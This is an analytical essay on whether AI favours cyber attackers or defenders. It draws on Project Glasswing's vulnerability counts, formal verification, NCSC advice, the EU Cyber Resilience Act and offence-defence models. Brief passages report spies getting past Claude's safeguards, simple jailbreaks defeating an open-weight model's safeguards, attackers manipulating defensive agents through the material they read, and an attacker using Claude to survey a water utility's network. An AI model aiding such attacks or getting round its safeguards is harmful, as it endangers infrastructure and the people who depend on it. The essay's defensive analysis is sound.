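AI's largest measured contribution to defence so far is in finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in about a month Anthropic and these partners found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

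Outsiders can't check most of the partners' results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that repairs partners quietly make to their own products don't appear in the public count. That count covers only the open-source software that Anthropic itself examined. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
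| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

The reviewers confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they examined, but they examined only a sixth of all candidates and prioritized those that looked serious. The rest may be less reliable. The model also often overstates severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

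*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service, started by Anthropic in October, that sends unreviewed AI bug reports to open-source projects that volunteer for it. Early results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest how much work this leaves to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that curl's maintainers decided 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Curl has had years of close scrutiny, so other projects may have more undiscovered flaws.

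VulnCheck calls the project disappointing, mainly because Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed in November, 15 more than in September. But the summary totals rose by 208 over the same two months, from 421 fixes to 629. Details of a flaw appear in the ledger only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic should reconcile the two counts.

Even at the higher count of 208 fixes every eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, assuming Anthropic sent them nothing new. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong or not worth fixing, which would shorten the queue. Volunteers write many of the repairs, and some told Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code are much faster, and used another Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a separate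 service.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if the programme worked and maintainers repaired flaws before attackers found them.

A fix then has to travel down the supply chain. Suppose a maintainer takes two weeks, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, the software house takes another 30 days to include the fix in its label program, and the factory installs it after an average wait of six months. The total is about 226 days, and it would still be about 213 if AI cut the maintainer's part to one day. Someone also has to decide which fixes matter. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive as saying that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Digital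 Watch's *UK’s NCSC warns AI could expose software vulnerabilities at scale* reports that the agency had warned of such a wave in May and advised organisations to start with systems that face the internet.

AI may also help plants defend themselves. The October announcement that Kovacs describes included a programme to bring Claude to defenders of operational technology through 11 firms.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

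Finding flaws one at a time never establishes that none remain. A test tries particular inputs, and there are too many to try them all. An input of just 20 bytes, about the length of a short address line, can take

$$256^{20} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$$

different values. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that a program behaves properly for every permitted input. It used to take experts years, so few programs had it.

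In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that there were hundreds of these bugs and that Claude also prepared fixes. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, far more than people could read.

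Nobody has to read the proofs, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it hardly matters if the AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. This makes proofs unusually well suited to AI, whereas a person still has to establish whether an AI's flaw report is right.

The guarantee is narrow, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, and inputs under 64 megabytes. Within those limits, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because they are a common way into a computer. But the proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a processor design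 that few office or factory PCs use, and don't automatically carry over to other processors. Repairs to the source code should still help everyone.

A proof of this kind would not have stopped the attacks on npm either. A package that steals passwords can run without crashing. The proof covers accidental errors in one version of a library, not whether the publisher of the next version has malicious intent.

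### Government trials and models of dependence

In a UK pilot by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, the NCSC and AISI, teams used AI to search public government code and recorded 407 findings. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* reports that departments checked the findings and fixed all the critical ones. Officials concluded that how teams fitted AI into their work mattered more than which model they used. The total doesn't show how many of the findings an ordinary scanner would have caught, so the pilot is better evidence that searching code with AI is practical than that it beats older methods.

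AISI also spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models found previously unknown weaknesses, including one that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Exploiting it took five separate steps, so a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in computing fees, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

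The staff's time surely cost more. Simply having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time because it produced so many exaggerated warnings. Only experienced engineers who knew the system could tell which warnings mattered. A small software company may have the £1,000 but lack such engineers. The trial also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial system missed everything the AI agents did, while a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour.

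In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say AI helps them find weaknesses in the electricity grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. Such a model treats each substation, pipeline or water works as a point and each dependence as a link, then removes a point and traces the effects. It might show that a cold store's main power supply and its backup both rely on the same radio network. That would help defenders, because a firm can usually see only its own links. The officials' account establishes that they use AI in this way, but not that the model can predict how an actual failure spreads.

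### The NCSC's advice of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the day AISI announced that two models had solved its Zero Energy range, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency says there that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is likely to be out of date. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency thinks it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

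The agency wants organisations to start with their internet-connected systems, disconnecting those that don't need to be online and installing fixes on the rest within hours rather than days. Next, it wants them to replace or take offline old systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and to assume until then that intruders may already be inside. For the wider network, it recommends stronger logins, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

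A pea factory can't update its freezing tunnel within hours. For such equipment, disconnecting from the internet matters more than updating quickly, since the deadline applies to systems that stay connected. The factory should take the tunnel's controller off the internet and save its fast repairs for the gateway through which the builder connects. The deadline also conflicts with the advice to delay adopting new versions, but mostly for the small group of systems that remain exposed. A software house can install urgent fixes on its gateway at once and still wait a week before adding a new package version to its label program.

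### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. It applies to manufacturers anywhere in the world that sell hardware or software in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including products already on the market. If they sell there, the maker of the tunnel's controller, the tunnel's builder and the software house would all have to report, but the pea factory would not, because it only uses their products. The Act exempts free software published outside any commercial activity, as well as cars, aircraft and medical devices, which have their own rules.

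A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or an incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, which could give the factory time to disconnect a machine before a fix exists.

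Most of Project Glasswing's findings fall outside this duty because nobody has exploited them. Google counts only about 18 exploited flaws a month worldwide, so reports about flaws are unlikely to overwhelm the authorities. But the 24-hour deadline starts only when the manufacturer knows of the problem. SolarWinds did not notice its intruders for well over a year, and the deadline would not have brought its warning forward by even a day.

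The Act's other main duties begin on 11 December 2027 and generally apply to products sold from that date on. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates, normally for at least five years, and for longer if customers can expect to keep the product longer. They will also have to list the product's direct components, but they won't have to publish the list. Neither duty will cover a controller that a factory buys in 2026, which could still be running in 2040 because its working life is 10 to 15 years.

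## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

If a factory buys a controller in 2026 and runs it until 2040, both attackers and defenders will have had fourteen more years of AI progress by then. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking easier relative to defending, or the reverse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could affect this balance and the character of cyber conflict, and finds the field too varied for a single answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the balance also depends on decisions about research funding, deployment standards and access to models. The main arguments on each side are sound for some members of a supply chain and weak for others.

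### Chismon's argument for the attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that AI agents suit attackers better than defenders. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. In Martin's account, the argument has four premises:

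1. An attack has a clear sign of success, and automated systems work well when they get one.
2. A defensive action often has no such sign.
3. A failed attack merely fails, while a wrong defensive action can disrupt the live system it should protect.
4. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

If all four hold, defenders can't hand work to agents as freely as attackers can, and attacks will grow faster than automated defences.

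The claim that attackers can tell when they have succeeded is strongest for breaking in, because a login either works or fails, and weaker for the later stages of an attack. The spies who used Claude in 2025 had to check its reports because Claude had no way to confirm whether a document it had found was really secret. In the PLCBench trials, agents that could observe less of an industrial process caused the intended effect less often. An attacker in another country who wants to spoil a factory's peas may be no better able to see the result than the factory's night-shift workers.

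Defenders can tell whether their work succeeded in some jobs but not in others. A firm that had no break-in last month doesn't know whether its alarms work or nobody tried to break in. But a developer who finds a flaw before release can often write a test that makes the program fail, repair the code and run the test again. By Chismon's reasoning, AI should help most with flaws that a test can confirm. It should help much less with mistakes such as a missing permission check, which someone can recognise only if they know how the program should behave.

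*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the flaws disclosed by 13 large American firms that received Claude Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing with those disclosed by 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic bars from its models. At the firms with early access, disclosures slightly more than doubled both for flaws that have an automatic test and for flaws that lack one, with no clear difference between the two kinds. These firms were evidently able to find flaws with AI even without an automatic test, though doing so may have taken their engineers more time.

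A bad firewall rule or overnight update can disrupt live systems, but there is little risk of this when repairing code that nobody is using yet, because the developer can discard a bad repair. Chismon accepts that some defensive work is safe to automate, and suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. In the pea factory, an AI model that summarises security warnings for the staff would pass easily. An agent that updates the label program at night might pass if staff can easily restore the old version. An agent that adjusts the freezing tunnel would fail, because the damage to the peas could not be reversed.

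*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI agents and the EU Cyber Resilience Act, cites an experiment with 23 simulated contests, in which defending agents repaired 54.3 percent of the flaws and attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 percent of the time. These percentages measure different things, and a defender who repairs half of the flaws leaves the other half open. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, as Chismon would expect when mistakes on live systems count against defenders. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but with so few contests, a real lead of 20 points for either side could have gone undetected.

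His claim that failed attempts do attackers little harm holds only where nobody is watching for attacks. Lohn's calculations showed that an attacker's chance of success falls quickly when the defender notices even a small share of attempts.

Defenders need human approval partly for institutional reasons. Chismon remarks that a company's directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that took down the same systems, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that defenders in critical sectors lack standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, a constraint that attackers don't have. Better testing could ease this constraint. The NCSC is working on Cyber Shield, a system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. But defensive agents also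 bring a new weakness, because attackers can manipulate them through the material they read (*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026).

Chismon is persuasive about running networks and plants, but much less so about developing software. He forecast that attacks would grow, and the NCSC reported a rise two months later, which gives his forecast some support, though the agency published no figures.

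### One repair for every customer

The best argument for defenders is that a supplier shared by thousands of firms can send one repair to all of them, just as one altered update can reach them all. For this to favour defence overall, defenders must remove flaws faster than programmers add them, and customers must install the repairs before attackers exploit the flaws.

Suppose programmers add $a$ flaws to a body of software each month and defenders remove a share $r$ of those present. The stock of flaws then settles at

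$$F = \frac{a}{r}$$

If developers add 100 flaws a month and remove 5 percent of the existing ones, the stock of flaws settles at 2,000. AI affects both rates. Mosk cites field experiments in which a coding assistant helped developers complete about a quarter more tasks. If new flaws also rise by a quarter and AI doubles the removal rate, the stock falls to 1,250. If AI doubles both the removal rate and the amount of new code, and the code is no better, the stock stays at 2,000. Nobody has measured both rates for the same software, so it is not known whether flaws are running out anywhere.

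Mosk's figures do show that removal has sped up. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 a month to an average of 29 per firm. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32.

Despite the extra work, the firms took no longer than before to fix flaws that an outside programme had reported to them. The main Linux distributions, which pass many such fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so. However, these measures cover only flaws that firms have fixed and published. Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 additional disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in their first month or so. The two numbers cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is large enough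 to suggest a large backlog of unpublished flaws.

The additional disclosures did not obviously help or hurt attackers. About 6.5 of the flaws these firms published each month were exploited within three months, both before and after monthly disclosures rose from roughly 380 to 850. The share exploited within one month of publication fell by about two thirds, but the extra disclosures alone would roughly halve the share exploited, since 6.5 is 1.7 percent of 380 and 0.8 percent of 850. Mosk acknowledges this and calls the fall suggestive rather than established. Defenders removed flaws that attackers weren't using, so any benefit will come later, if attackers would otherwise have found those flaws with better models.

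Part of the benefit may have reached other firms. Outside researchers who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They apparently switched to code where they faced less competition from AI. The size of this shift is uncertain because some of the decline may have started before the launch.

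The argument is weakest for customers, because a repair protects only those who install it and can also show attackers where to look. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this second risk with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built working attacks from fixes that the maker of a popular web browser had published but not yet delivered to users.

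A little algebra shows when publishing a fix makes customers safer. Let $p$ be the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw anyway, $q$ the chance that they use it once the fix is public, and $u$ the share of customers who still lack the fix at that point. If an attack reaches every unprotected customer, the fix reduces the expected number of victims when

$$q \times u < p$$

If $p$ were 2 percent and $q$ were 10 percent, both invented values, customers would be safer on average if fewer than a fifth of them were still unprotected when the attack came. After 80 days, 12 percent of fixes would still be waiting at plants that stop for maintenance every three months, and 78 percent at plants that stop once a year, so the first group would be safer and the second worse off. AI raises $q$, as Ament and colleagues' experiment illustrates, but it also raises $p$, so leaving flaws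 hidden becomes less safe too.

### How long a head start lasts

Developers can give defenders an advantage by letting them use a new model first. The advantage lasts until attackers get an equally capable model. Open-weight models are the attackers' most dependable source, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on the group's index of cyber skills, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, and reports that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the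 small difference between their estimates means little. Both estimates give defenders well under a year before open-weight models match the cyber skills of the best closed models.

In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), stated that models comparable to the company's Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. That may be slightly early. If GLM-5.3, released in August, trails the leading models by six to seven months, it matches those of January or February, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The paper also reported that in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other evidence also suggests that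 GLM's safeguards are weak. The non-profit SaferAI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that such progress makes it pointless to argue about restricting the best models. That is true only for those who can't use the six-month delay. If someone discovered a flaw in the label program on the first day of early access, the software house would have a fix ready after about 44 days, more than four months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. The pea factory, which stops for maintenance once a year, would need 226 days, longer than the gap of 183 to 213 days. If it stopped every three months, it would need about 90 days and have three months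 to spare.

Defenders' head start was never complete, since spies had already got past Claude's safeguards in 2025 and a state may have strong models of its own. It also left out Chinese firms, which had no access to Mythos Preview. Many of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which a European cold store might well own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price, poor infrastructure or another country's export rules could cut off other defenders in the same way. The arrival of open-weight models is partly good news for such firms, because they can run one on their own computers. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that one such model matched a leading one in defensive tests.

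### What happens when both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why the balance between attackers and defenders can change even if both end up with equal tools. Under a common definition, the balance is 3 to 1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million. If that ratio were fixed, $6 million would be just enough to beat a $2 million defence. But the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is easy to walk around, and doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful.

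Their model of software has $N$ undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find $A$ of them and the defender enough to find $D$. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

If both sides put in the same effort $x$, up to $N$, this becomes

$$x\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right)$$

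If there are 100 flaws and both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching mainly gives the attacker more flaws to use. The number the attacker can use peaks at 25, when each side finds half of the flaws. As both sides find more than half, the defender's finds leave the attacker with fewer to use, and when both find all 100, the attacker has none. Cheaper AI has the same effect as more effort on both sides, so it can favour attack at first and defence later. Early access to AI helps the defender at every stage. If the defender can always search twice as hard as the attacker, the peak falls to 12.5.

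Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Relaxing the first assumption probably helps defenders, because similar AI tools are likely to find similar flaws, and attackers lose any flaw that defenders also find. The fall in outside researchers' findings at the Glasswing firms fits this, though some researchers may have searched elsewhere. New flaws help attackers, because a defender who never catches up with them never reaches the point where few are left for attackers to find.

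The model treats discovering a flaw as removing it, which suits a browser that updates itself but not a freezing tunnel. If a share $u$ of the fixes is missing when the attacker arrives, the attacker's total becomes

$$x\left(1 - (1-u)\frac{x}{N}\right)$$

The table gives the result for 100 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | No fixes missing | 12% missing | 78% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
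| 25 | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 28 | 45 |
| 75 | 19 | 26 | 63 |
| 100 | 0 | 12 | 78 |

With 12 percent of fixes missing, the curve eventually turns in the defender's favour, though it never reaches zero. If more than half are missing, it never turns, and every improvement in AI on both sides helps the attacker. A plant that stops only once a year could easily be missing that many, at least on the machines an attacker can reach.

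A supply chain also has many defenders, and not all of them invest in security. In the model, if a supplier's effort stays at 10 while the attacker's rises from 10 to 50, the number of usable flaws rises from 9 to 45. The supplier's neighbours can't make up for this by improving their own security. If 45 of 50 connected firms each have a 0.2 percent chance of a break-in over some period and the other five, which are neglected, each have a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one break-in is 70 percent. Perfect security at the 45 would reduce it only to 67 percent. What an intruder can do after a break-in depends on how much the other firms trust the breached one, so restricting suppliers' connections can help more than another round of searching for flaws.

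The model also leaves out attacks that need no undiscovered flaw. A defender who had found every software flaw would still be vulnerable to an attacker with a stolen password. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, several developers' models reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

### Large software makers

Defenders probably gain more here (moderate confidence). These firms get new models early, employ people who can judge the results, and can deliver repairs to many customers automatically. Their work is mostly checkable and reversible, and Chismon's argument applies least to work of that kind. Observed outcomes in Mosk's study also support this conclusion, since disclosures more than doubled but repairs did not slow and exploitation did not visibly increase.

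The main reason to doubt that AI helps defenders more is that there is no visible sign yet that attackers are worse off. The study covers only 13 firms over about six months, and it could have missed a moderate rise or fall in the number of exploited flaws. Mosk expects any fall in attacks on unknown flaws to be delayed, because attackers had prepared many of the 2026 attacks before the launch. If the number of attacks on unknown flaws is still flat at the end of 2027, the case that defenders gain more will look much weaker. Finding flaws also doesn't stop attacks through hijacked maintainer accounts, which caused much of the harm in the npm attacks.

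### Small suppliers

AI probably helps attackers more than it helps small firms that manage their own systems. Confidence in that direction is moderate, but the size of the advantage is almost unknown because small firms report so few attacks. The argument is mostly economic, in that cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to target firms that used to be too small, while those firms' ability to respond hardly changes. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites research on "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets and face stronger attackers but cannot adopt AI defences. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, told BCS, a British professional body for computing, that the biggest emerging risk was a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for defence and those that cannot.

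Cheap AI can even add to a small supplier's work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* notes that a model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to dismiss it. A software company with two programmers could spend a week on such reports and have no time left for the real flaw in its label program.

Whether a firm gains from AI depends less on its size than on who maintains its systems. A haulier with five lorries that uses email and booking services run by large companies gets their security fixes automatically, so it may gain overall, at least until someone steals a password. A much larger firm may not gain if it runs its own server and neglects it.

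### Industrial operators

Attackers seem to be getting better at breaking into industrial systems (moderate confidence), but there is no good evidence yet that their ability to cause lasting physical damage has grown as much (low confidence in either direction). The US warning about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers supports the first claim. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) adds a case from January 2026, in which an attacker had broken into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The industrial security company Dragos found that the attacker then used Claude to study the network, and that the model identified systems connected with the industrial side. This reconnaissance might once have required an engineer.

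Rare equipment used to discourage attackers because few of them understood it. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that an attack on a single organisation can now be worthwhile because it costs "$3 and three minutes" with an AI model. That is hard to reconcile with Forescout's experiment, which cost $536 and took a working day of expert guidance. Newer models have surely narrowed the difference, but Wieczorek's figure is better read as a sales pitch than a measurement. He also points out that if only 12 copies of a control system exist, no company could afford to develop protection for it by hand, but AI agents may make that affordable.

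Operators still can't let those agents act freely, because Chismon's warning about live systems applies most strongly in a plant. Many operators also update their systems slowly, which puts them on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where equal progress by both sides helps attackers. Their most reliable protections, such as disconnecting the controllers, don't depend on AI, and neither does the threat. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, wrote in the summer of 2026 that Iran seemed to have come very close to cutting off water to ordinary Americans, in an attack that had "nothing whatsoever to do with AI".
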